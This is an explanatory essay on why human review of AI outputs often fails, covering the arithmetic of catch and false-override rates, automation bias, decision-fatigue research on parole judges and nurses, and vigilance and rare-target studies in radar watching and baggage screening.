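# Decision fatigue and misjudged AI capabilities: why human review of AI often fails

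## What a human check is supposed to do, and two ways it fails

In a human-in-the-loop system, a person must review or approve what an automated system does, or can override it. A radiologist who confirms a computer's reading of a scan works in such a system, and so does a programmer who approves each command before an AI coding agent runs it. The reviewer is whoever does the checking, even if their job title is operator, overseer or approver.

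Much of the case for using AI in risky settings depends on this check. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that policymakers, developers and the organisations that deploy AI agents have settled on the same remedy. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, so having a person present is not enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise asks for a tangible, positive effect on outcomes rather than a symbolic gesture.

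The worry that human checks may be weak is older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses chemical plants and flight decks, where designers thought human operators unreliable and automated as much of the job as they could. This left operators to do whatever the designers had not managed to automate, and to monitor a machine installed because it did the job better than they did. Meanwhile, the skills they needed to step in faded from lack of use. The "irony of automation" is that a more advanced system may depend more on its operator, whom it has left unprepared.

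### One inbox, three kinds of trust

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending. Four drafts contained a serious error. One described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and only five of the 20 physicians flagged it.

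At least 65% of the physicians missed each of the four errors, and only one physician corrected them all, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Figures in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* show that the average participant missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. So at least a fifth of the physicians edited each faulty draft but left the error in, which makes edits poor evidence that a draft was checked. Ninety per cent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance. The sample was small and no real patients were involved, but the participants were practising physicians doing a task from their normal work.

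A patient of such a practice could trust that the AI's drafts are usually right, that the physician is competent and conscientious, or that any message sent is safe because a physician has read it. In the simulation, the first two beliefs were fairly reasonable, since 14 of the 18 drafts were sound and the reviewers were qualified, but the third was wrong.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* makes the same point with a thought experiment. Two hospitals use the same AI tool, DocBot, to write treatment plans. AutoMedica carries out the plans automatically, while doctors at BetterTogether review them and may change them. We can't tell which hospital deserves more trust without knowing how many of DocBot's errors the doctors stop and how many good plans they make worse. Trust in a human-in-the-loop system is warranted when reliance on the human check matches the check's measured performance.

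### The arithmetic

Three quantities determine what a check is worth. The AI's error rate, *e*, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of those errors that the reviewer stops. The false-override rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes. Errors that the reviewer misses make up *e*(1 − *c*) of all outputs, and errors that the reviewer adds make up (1 − *e*)*f*, so

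remaining error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The formula assumes that a reviewer who catches an error also puts it right, and it counts all errors as equally bad. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong:

| Catch rate | False-override rate | Errors missed | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong outputs left | Outputs stopped or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no review | no review | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
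| 90% | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| 15% | 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 | 3 |
| 90% | 1% | 2 | about 10 | about 12 | about 28 |
| 15% | 1% | 17 | about 10 | about 27 | about 13 |

In the two rows without false overrides, the good reviewer lets two errors through and the poor one lets through seventeen, yet their approval logs look much the same to a manager, with 982 approvals in one and 997 in the other. The poor reviewer's three rejections in 1,000 are also what the good reviewer would produce if the AI made only three or four errors. The number of rejections reflects *e* multiplied by *c*, so nobody can work out *c* without learning *e* some other way. Bainbridge noticed something similar in control rooms, where managers made operators keep a log to hold their attention. She wrote that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

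One way around the problem is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer stops, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend for AI agents. But Bainbridge warned that if designers artificially raise a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, the operators will stop trusting the computer.

The rows with a false-override rate of 1% show that review can do harm. At that rate, the reviewer spoils about 10 of the 980 correct outputs. With a 15% catch rate, the reviewer fixes only 3 of the 20 errors, so about 27 outputs end up wrong, compared with 20 without review. Review lowers the number of errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, which at these values of *e* and *f* means the reviewer must catch more than 49% of errors. If the AI's error rate falls below about 1% while the false-override rate stays at 1%, review increases the number of errors even if the reviewer catches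 every original one.

Telling reviewers to be stricter does not get rid of the problem. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as signal detection, a framework from psychology that separates a person's ability to tell wrong from right from the person's readiness to object. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the standard measure of that ability for people who check AI-assisted work. In the notation used above it is

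*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*c*) − Φ⁻¹(*f*)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer with a catch rate of 15% and a false-override rate of 1% has a *d′* of about 1.3. If an employer orders this reviewer to catch 90% of errors, and the reviewer gets no better at recognising them, the model implies a false-override rate of about 50%. Roughly 490 of the 980 correct outputs would go in the bin. To reach 90% while spoiling only 1% takes a *d′* of about 3.6, and that requires better information, more skill or more time.

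A missed error and a needless objection are seldom equally bad. Under the same paper's rule, the best threshold depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. With 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, a reviewer should want strong evidence before objecting, unless missing an error is far worse than objecting needlessly. It clearly is for the child with ketoacidosis, so many needless objections would be acceptable in that case.

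### Two standards of success

Whether a human check succeeds depends on what it is compared with. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) name two standards in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person would unaided. The choice of standard should depend on what would happen if the two did not work together. BetterTogether's doctors have to improve on DocBot if it would otherwise run on its own. If the doctors would otherwise write the plans themselves, they must do at least as well with DocBot as without it.

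An arrangement can pass one test and fail the other, and on average this seems to happen. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. The combination beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 standard deviations short of the better of the person and the AI, which is a tougher comparison than either test. The studies cover many kinds of joint work besides checking, their results vary widely, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction with only small human audits. The averages therefore cannot be used to predict how a particular review will turn out, but they are evidence against assuming that adding a person to an AI improves on the AI.

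*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) shows when a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. It assumes that the AI is the more accurate of the two, and that the final decision can differ from the AI's answer only where the person disagrees with it. Under those assumptions, the pair beats both of its members if and only if the AI is wrong more often than right in the cases where the person overrules it. This is the same break-even condition as before, derived more generally.

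Campagner and colleagues then looked at seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer (a simulated AI in five of the seven) and made a final decision. In three studies, the clinicians and AI together were more accurate than either alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the unaided clinicians, and overrides turned a right answer into a wrong one at least as often as they corrected a wrong one. They call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI wears down people's willingness to correct it. The AI's accuracy alone may be enough to explain the pattern, because a better AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to override by mistake.

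### A reviewer who has stopped looking

The first way a check can fail is that the reviewer approves something without examining it. People who use AI agents call this approval fatigue when it happens with repeated requests for permission. The term doesn't identify the cause, and there are at least four possible ones, which call for different remedies.

The reviewer may be tired. Decision fatigue is the hypothesis that making many decisions tires people mentally and makes their later decisions worse. If it is right, reviewers should do worse late in a session and recover after a break. Reviewers may also be habituated, meaning that they have learned to respond automatically to a repeated prompt. A habituated reviewer will click "approve" just as quickly when well rested, so reducing the number of prompts might help much more than a break would.

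Errors may also be too rare to hold a reviewer's attention. Psychologists distinguish the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch, from the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The prevalence effect can appear from the start of a shift. Sometimes the reviewer has no time, and a physician with a full inbox and patients waiting may skim drafts deliberately. The remedy for that is more staff.

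Studies often don't separate these causes. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes "automation complacency" as the state in which clinicians are least likely to catch errors, and lists its conditions as a generally reliable system, several tasks at once and the end of a shift. The term therefore covers the rarity of errors, workload and tiredness. Biro and colleagues suggested both a vigilance decrement and overwork as reasons for the missed drafts, but their simulation could not separate the two because every physician did the same task.

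### A reviewer with a wrong picture of the system

A rested and attentive reviewer can still fail by misjudging what the AI does well. Miscalibration is a gap between how reliable a person thinks a system is and how reliable it actually is. Someone who overestimates the system is prone to automation bias, which means accepting its recommendation instead of searching for evidence themselves, and the catch rate falls. Someone who underestimates it rejects good outputs, and false overrides rise. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* cites a 1997 analysis by Parasuraman and Riley, who named these two patterns misuse and disuse of automation. One proposed remedy for automation bias is cognitive forcing, which requires the reviewer to record a judgment before seeing the system's answer.

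A reviewer's mistaken view of AI can also be limited to one kind of error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work that had been wrongly marked 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2, with a list beside it stating which answers were correct. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half read that an AI had. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from an AI ended up 22% further from the fair grade than those who believed it came from a colleague. When the mark was too lenient, its stated source made no detectable difference.

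Each teacher judged a single wrongly marked exercise and was randomly assigned a label, so neither tiredness nor habituation can explain the gap. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of it to teachers' belief in the AI's ability and responsibility. That explanation is less certain than the effect, because teachers in both versions rated the AI well below the human colleague on average, yet evidently still deferred to a strict one.

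### How one failure may feed the other

The two failures may reinforce each other. Someone who believes a system is reliable has little reason to check it, and so is unlikely to discover if that belief is false. Of the 20 errors in the 1,000 outputs, a reviewer who catches 90% finds 18 and would estimate the AI's error rate at 1.8%, close to the true 2%. A reviewer who catches 15% finds three and would estimate it at 0.3%. Unless the missed errors come to light later, the second reviewer has reason to think that careless checking is safe. Distrust could also sustain itself, because a reviewer who habitually replaces the AI's output never learns whether it was right.

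Some older evidence fits. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites experiments in which people caught fewer failures when a system was more reliable, and others in which higher trust was associated with less effective monitoring. Operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of error, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. But these are mostly associations, and a system's actual reliability could both raise trust and reduce checking without the two reinforcing each other. Checking less may also be sensible when a system almost never fails.

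The loop is therefore a hypothesis, but it can be tested. If it is right, reviewers who check less should rate the system higher than its record justifies, and showing them the errors they missed should make them check more. If they see those errors and still approve outputs without reading them, the cause is something other than a wrong belief about the system, such as habit or lack of time.

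## Parole judges and telephone nurses: does decision fatigue exist?

Tiredness is the most familiar explanation for careless review, but most of the evidence for it comes from jobs that don't involve AI. The best-known study of decision fatigue, published in 2011, looked at Israeli parole hearings and found that rulings grew harsher over a session and became more lenient again after a break. A 2025 study of Swedish telephone nurses, designed to exclude other explanations, found almost no effect.

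### The parole study

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made over 50 days. The judges presided over two parole boards that handled about 40% of Israel's parole requests. They decided between 14 and 35 cases a day, spending about six minutes on each, and two food breaks divided the day into three sessions.

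Judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of each session. This share fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break. All eight judges were more favourable early in a session than late. A case's position in the session still mattered after the researchers adjusted for the severity of the crime, time served, previous imprisonments and whether a rehabilitation programme was available. The size of the drop depends partly on the cutoff. It was about 65 percentage points over the first 95% of cases in each session, which the graph shows, but about 45 over the first 80%.

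Danziger and colleagues suggested that as judges tire, they simplify their work by keeping the status quo, which means refusing parole. Refusal did look easier, since favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, and the written verdicts for favourable rulings were almost twice as long. But the researchers did not measure the judges' mental state and could not tell whether rest, food or a better mood brought the rate of favourable rulings back up.

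The share of favourable rulings does not show that the later rulings were worse. In the signal-detection terms used earlier, a judge who grants parole less often may have become less able to tell good candidates from bad ones, or may simply have become stricter.

### Case order and time limits

The argument works only if the order of cases had nothing to do with their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a panel judge, and concluded that the order was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, and they were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they adjusted for legal representation. Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the decline was still as large.

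Glöckner's own objection is that time limits could produce the same pattern without fatigue. He simulated a judge who never tires, hears cases in random order and has a rough time limit for each session. If the next case looks too long to finish, this judge takes the break first. Because favourable rulings take longer, the cases that fit into the last few minutes are mostly refusals. With five minutes left in the simulation, 12% of the cases that would end favourably would still fit, compared with 46% of those that would end in refusal. Since 36% of all cases end favourably, only about 13% of the cases the judge would start at that point would end favourably. The postponed cases then open the next session and raise its initial rate of favourable rulings. The simulated curve had much the same shape and size as the real one.

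This explanation requires the judge to guess which cases will be long, but Danziger and colleagues said that judges knew nothing about the next case. When Glöckner removed this foresight from the simulation, the pattern disappeared. A smaller drop of roughly 15% returned when he cut the last 5% of cases from each session, as in the original graph, and let successive rulings resemble each other slightly. The simulation therefore shows that judges who never tire could produce the pattern, but not that this is how these judges produced it.

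A later study in the same setting supports a smaller effect. Meier, Levav and colleagues collected 804 further rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008 for *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (2025). The share of prisoners released fell from about 60% to around 30% as a session went on. Lawyers did not account for the fall, and the researchers found little sign that it came from judges aiming for a set session length. Two of the researchers had also worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication.

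The two papers also describe the order of cases differently. According to the 2011 paper, it depended on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, with rare exceptions. In the 2025 paper, officials said that the prison service set the order at random, and only about 40% of the prisoners had a lawyer. Either arrangement could make the order arbitrary, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution.

Meier and colleagues also came closer than the original study to measuring whether late rulings were worse. They estimated that each extra percentage point in a prisoner's chance of parole lowered the chance of a return to prison by 0.6 points. If the order was arbitrary, refusing people because of their place in the queue led to more reoffending. The estimate does not show why judges refused them, and Meier and colleagues mention hunger and mood as possible reasons, as well as mental fatigue.

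A moderate order effect on these parole boards is therefore credible, though a fall to zero is not. The effect may not extend to other courts. Meier and colleagues cite research that found the opposite pattern among asylum judges, who were less likely to grant asylum to the day's earlier applicants.

### The theory of ego depletion

The idea of decision fatigue grew out of the psychologist Roy Baumeister's theory of ego depletion. According to the theory, self-control and difficult choices draw on a single limited mental resource, which runs down with use and recovers with rest. In a typical experiment, one group does a task that demands self-control while another does an easy version, and then both do a second demanding task. If the theory is right, the first group should do worse on the second task.

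When 23 laboratories ran such an experiment together, with 2,142 participants, the difference was 0.04 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Glöckner contrasts this with the parole study, where a fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations, almost fifty times as much. A morning of parole hearings is more taxing than a short laboratory task, so a larger effect in court would not be surprising, but a gap this wide suggests that something besides depletion contributed to the fall.

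Researchers have since moved towards explanations based on motivation, according to *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026). In these explanations, mental effort feels more burdensome after long work, so people choose to make less of it rather than running out of anything. The failed replications are less of a problem for these explanations. They also imply that people can overcome fatigue when they have a strong enough reason to, so an effect might appear in one workplace and not in another.

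### Medical records and the time of day

Many studies in medicine fit the hypothesis. *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) examined 262,456 consultations with 2,909 Australian doctors. The doctors prescribed antibiotics to 10% of their first patients of the day and 16.6% of their fortieth. Prescriptions for statins, which help prevent heart disease, fell from 4.7% to 1.9%, and those for osteoporosis drugs from 1.7% to 0.4%.

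The researchers had predicted these opposite trends. Antibiotics are often the quick way to satisfy a patient, while a preventive drug takes some explaining. The three trends also appeared in separate data from 2000 to 2003. The researchers had also predicted that opioids and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, would rise like antibiotics, but opioids showed no clear change and benzodiazepines fell slightly.

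But the mix of patients also changes over the day. For example, older people might book routine check-ups in the morning, and parents might bring in feverish children after school. Antibiotic prescriptions would then rise and statin prescriptions would fall even if the doctors never tired. Maier and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, but not for the reason for the visit. And since doctors recorded about 15 consultations a day on average, they saw a fortieth patient only on unusually busy days.

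Looking at a single complaint can reduce this problem. Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, did so with records of about two million visits to Israeli military clinics. Among patients with an upper respiratory infection, physicians prescribed antibiotics to 9.7% at eight in the morning and 8.8% at four in the afternoon, with no consistent trend in between. Soldiers differ from Australian patients in many ways, but we would expect this result if a changing mix of complaints had caused much of the Australian rise.

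Gutman and colleagues nevertheless concluded that decision fatigue influenced the physicians. Between the same hours, the share of visits that led to sick leave fell from 12.4% to 8.0%, and emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0%, with a dip after lunch. Tired physicians might well make such choices, but soldiers who are too ill to work probably come in first thing, and physicians have less time to watch a doubtful case when the clinic is about to close. The study recorded the hour of each visit but not how long the physician had been working.

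The hypothesis is also very flexible, because researchers can describe almost any change after the fact as a move towards the easier option. They have used it to explain why judges refuse parole, why doctors agree to prescribe antibiotics and why military physicians refuse sick leave. Kruer, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine*, note that researchers have no agreed way to measure decision fatigue in medicine. The team chose its own five kinds of event, such as prescribing drugs that counteract each other, and followed 43 hospital physicians over 1,306 working days. These events did not become more common as physicians worked more days in a row.

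Each additional patient raised the odds of at least one event that day by about 11%. Most of this increase could occur simply because more patients mean more chances for something to go wrong. At least one event occurred on 23% of days, and the median load was 13 patients. If every patient carried the same risk however busy the physician was, a fourteenth patient would raise the odds by about 9%. The result from Kruer and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that a heavy load makes physicians' decisions worse.

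### The Swedish nurses

The best test so far avoids most of these problems. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 231,076 calls handled by 174 specialist nurses at a Swedish telephone service for people with any medical problem. The nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen, on a five-step scale from "wait" to "immediately". The study was a Registered Report, meaning that the journal accepted the hypotheses and methods before the researchers had access to the data, so they could not search for a pattern first and call it fatigue afterwards.

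They had already used 203,100 earlier assessments to find fair comparisons. One was between nurses whose shifts overlapped in the afternoon. By then, nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, while nurses on the afternoon shift had worked for 0.6 hours and handled about 4. Both groups took calls from the same queue at the same time, in close to random order. The nurses also came largely from the same pool of staff, who rotated between shifts. The overlap was therefore a natural experiment, roughly equivalent to assigning callers at random to tired and fresh nurses.

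The other comparison was between calls before and after a break of 8 to 40 minutes. To ensure nurses had been working hard, the researchers used only breaks with at least five calls on either side and no more than five minutes between calls. The two comparisons used 9,648 and 4,940 calls, far fewer than the headline figure.

Andersson and colleagues tested two predictions. If fatigue makes thinking take more effort, tired nurses should gather less information and rely more on what they already expect. They would then more often give the rating they personally use most for that type of call, such as chest pain. They would also give higher urgency ratings on average, since sending a doubtful case to a doctor is safe and avoids further questions.

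| Comparison | Outcome | Estimated effect of fatigue (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping shifts | Nurse's usual rating | odds ratio 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | about 67 |
| Overlapping shifts | Urgency | 0.05 standard deviations (−0.002 to 0.10) | about 22 |
| Before and after breaks | Nurse's usual rating | odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | about 26 |
| Before and after breaks | Urgency | −0.04 standard deviations (−0.10 to 0.02) | about 48 |

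The researchers wrote that they "looked long and hard for decision fatigue but couldn't find it." An odds ratio above 1, or an urgency difference above 0, would fit decision fatigue, but both estimates from the breaks were slightly in the opposite direction.

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 22 for no difference means that the data were 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had an effect in the predicted direction. It does not mean that the odds against decision fatigue are 22 to 1, because those also depend on what one believed beforehand:

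odds after the data = Bayes factor × odds before the data

Someone who thought both hypotheses equally likely should now be about 96% confident that there is no difference. Someone who had been 90% sure of decision fatigue should now be about 71% confident that there is no difference.

The factor of 22 is less decisive than it sounds, because a Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the rival hypothesis predicts. The researchers' statistical model allowed for differences with a standard deviation of 10, on an urgency scale that runs only from 0 to 4. When the rival hypothesis predicts effects that large, the Bayes factor can favour no effect even if a small effect exists. If the rival instead predicted differences of around 0.2 standard deviations, the size the study was designed to detect, a standard approximation puts the Bayes factor for the same urgency result close to 1, which favours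 neither hypothesis.

The intervals are a better guide, and they rule out a large effect. Two of the four researchers had earlier reported an effect twice the target of 0.2 among orthopaedic surgeons, who scheduled operations for about 40% of their first patients in a half-day shift and 20% of their last. All four intervals for the nurses exclude an effect that large. Even at the top of the interval for urgency in the overlapping shifts, nurses would rate about one call in seven a step higher after most of a working day.

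In the same data, time of day is a misleading measure of decision fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. Differences between callers are a likelier explanation than fatigue, because nurses who had done very different amounts of work gave nearly the same ratings when they took calls at the same hour. The callers may differ, for instance, because ordinary clinics close in the evening.

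### What the nurse study leaves open

Andersson and colleagues measured shifts in judgment, not errors. If tired nurses rated some calls too high and as many too low, the average would stay the same. The researchers also didn't ask the nurses how tired they felt, and inferred breaks from gaps between calls, some of which may have been spent on paperwork. Software guided the nurses through each caller's symptoms, which might protect against lapses, and they had an average of nearly five minutes between calls. People who decide faster and without such help could respond differently.

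Allan and colleagues had studied a very similar job in 2019 and found that 150 nurses on a medical helpline made more cautious decisions the longer they had gone without a break. The Swedish researchers tested almost the same prediction by comparing decisions around breaks, and found no such change. Their result deserves more weight because they fixed their analysis in advance, but a difference between the two workplaces could also explain the disagreement.

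Choudhury and Saravanan cite the negative result but still treat decision fatigue as real, and list ten causes of it drawn from 23 studies, which do not include the Swedish one. Their review is a useful catalogue of what researchers have proposed, but it does little to settle whether the effect exists, because they largely assume that decision fatigue was present in those studies. One of the 23, on 39,157 court cases, reported effects on pretrial release that Choudhury and Saravanan themselves call "small and inconsistent".

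On present evidence, a few hours of ordinary decision-making probably do not cause a large drop in the quality of judgment across all kinds of work. Smaller effects may exist in particular settings, possibly including the Israeli parole boards. We can conclude little from this about lost sleep, which is a different kind of tiredness, or about watching for rare signals over long periods, where there is separate evidence of a decline.

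A reviewer who approves more cases towards the end of a session is not necessarily tired. The cases may have become easier, or the reviewer may have saved the difficult ones for later. A proper test would copy the Swedish design by comparing reviewers who had done different amounts of work but were checking the same kind of material at the same time of day. It would also plant known errors in the material, which the Swedish study did not do. Breaks and shorter shifts would make sense if the reviewers who had done more work caught fewer of those errors. If both groups missed the same ones, the employer would have to look for another cause.

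## Radar watchers and baggage screeners: why rare errors are missed

The Swedish nurses had to make a judgment on every call, but someone who reviews a reliable AI system mostly finds nothing wrong. That makes the job closer to watching a radar screen or searching luggage for bombs. Psychologists have studied such work since the Second World War, and the evidence that people miss things while doing it is much stronger than the evidence for decision fatigue.

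### Mackworth's clock

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his laboratory version of the job. For two hours, people watched a clock hand move in regular steps against a plain white background and had to report the occasional double jump. Detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that, a pattern that became known as the vigilance decrement after Mackworth published his results in 1948.

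Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a half-hour break, a telephone call, or telling people how well they were doing could reduce or even eliminate it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Resource theories hold that watching uses up a limited mental supply, much as self-control does in the theory of ego depletion. Other researchers blame boredom, because the task gives people so little to do that their minds wander. Watchers may instead notice the signals about as well as before but become less willing to say "yes", perhaps because they start out expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. Mackworth's results fit boredom better than exhaustion, since a telephone call hardly seems restful enough to refill an exhausted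 supply.

*Beyond detection rate* points out that the detection rate alone cannot show whether watchers' ability has declined. As with the parole judges, a fall could also reflect a stricter standard for saying "yes". Researchers therefore count false alarms too, since a stricter watcher raises fewer of them. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that the ability to tell signals apart usually declined during a watch.

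Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this decline could be an illusion. In many modern experiments, people raise so few false alarms that the number can barely fall. If they become stricter about what they report, only their detections drop, and the standard formula shows a loss of ability. To test this, the researchers had people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. One group's stream also contained other animals, which were easier to mistake for targets and appeared as often as the targets did. Judging only by responses to these two kinds of animal, this group became stricter over time but no worse at telling them apart.

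Newer methods also estimate lapses, moments when a person isn't attending at all. The first study to use one found more lapses, a stricter standard for saying "yes" and some loss of ability. Hemmerich and colleagues report that later studies confirmed only the lapses and the stricter standard. Klein and Feltmate think it is wrong to rule out a loss of ability in every kind of watch, and they expect no single explanation to cover all the findings. Still, recent work mostly supports wandering attention and growing reluctance to say "yes" as explanations. Depleted resources could also cause lapses, so they remain a possible explanation.

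The decline is also less certain in real jobs than in front of Mackworth's clock. European rules allow airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, had screeners work for an hour in a laboratory, some of them with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes. Both groups kept up their performance, and the breaks made no difference. In a four-month study at a European airport, screeners worked for up to an hour, and their catch rate fell with time only when they had many images to inspect per minute. Buser suggests that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. Suitcases are more varied than a clock face, and each one requires a search and a decision, which may help hold a screener's attention.

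### The same threats in more bags

A well-rested screener can still miss a large share of threats if threats are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This increase in misses when targets are rare is called the prevalence effect. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, the researchers describe a later experiment with the same 20 guns and knives hidden among either 40 bags or 1,000. Volunteers missed about 20% of the weapons with 40 bags and about 40% with 1,000.

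Wolfe and Van Wert put a target in 98% of the images to test whether people who answer "no" hundreds of times in a row press the button too soon. According to their abstract, quoted by Schneier (2010) in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, people raised more false alarms and became much slower to say "no", but did not rush their very frequent "yes" answers. In a second experiment, the researchers made targets gradually more and less common over 1,000 trials. People's readiness to say "yes" and the time they took to say "no" rose and fell with the frequency of targets, while their ability to tell targets apart stayed the same.

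Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, summarises the usual explanation, which is that when targets are rare, people demand stronger evidence before they say "yes" and give up the search sooner.

Professionals are susceptible too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found the effect among trained radiologists and officers of the Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at US airports. One of the radiology studies, by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), tested expert mammographers in clinical practice.

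How often each kind of target appears also matters. Players of a baggage-screening game looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted these 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of this gap could be because players were less familiar with the rarest items. But if the same pattern holds for AI output, a reviewer could be good at catching an AI's usual mistakes and still miss most of its unusual ones.

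### Why a good reviewer may miss nine errors in ten

Signal detection theory shows how rarity alone can have this effect. The theory assumes that the screener forms an impression of how suspicious each bag looks, represented by a number, *x*. For harmless bags, the values of *x* form a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For bags with a threat, they form a second curve of the same width, centred on *d′*. The sensitivity, *d′*, is therefore the distance between the centres of the two curves. The more the curves overlap, the harder it is to tell the bags apart.

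The screener stops every bag for which *x* is above some cutoff, the criterion *k*. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, then

catch rate = Φ(*d′* − *k*)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−*k*)

A false alarm is the screener's equivalent of a false override. Raising *k* lowers both rates, and lowering it raises both.

The best criterion is the point at which stopping a bag and letting it through have the same expected cost. If *p* is the share of bags that contain a threat, and the two bell curves are equally wide, it works out as

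*k* = *d′*/2 + (1/*d′*) × ln[ ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

Suppose that *d′* is 2 and that the two mistakes are equally bad. If half the bags contain a threat, the expression in square brackets equals 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the best criterion is 1. The screener catches Φ(1), or 84%, of the threats. If 1% of bags contain a threat, the expression equals 99 and its logarithm is about 4.6. The best criterion rises to 3.3, and the same screener, with the same eyesight and effort, catches Φ(−1.3), or about 10%.

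| Threats per 1,000 bags | Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | Best criterion | Catch rate | Threats missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 79 | 79 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.3 | 10% | 9 | fewer than 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.1 | 44% | about 6 | 16 |
| 10 | 99 | 1.0 | 84% | about 2 | 157 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best criterion misses nine threats out of ten. A screener who kept the criterion at 1 would catch about seven more threats per 1,000 bags but raise about 157 more false alarms. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion catches 44% of threats. If it is 99 times as bad, the best criterion is 1 again and catches 84%, but the screener must stop about 157 harmless bags to find eight threats. Missing a bomb is clearly worse than 99 needless bag searches. It is less clear that missing an error in an AI's routine letter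 is worse than 99 needless checks, and a manager who complains about every delay in effect tells the clerk checking the letters that false alarms are serious mistakes.

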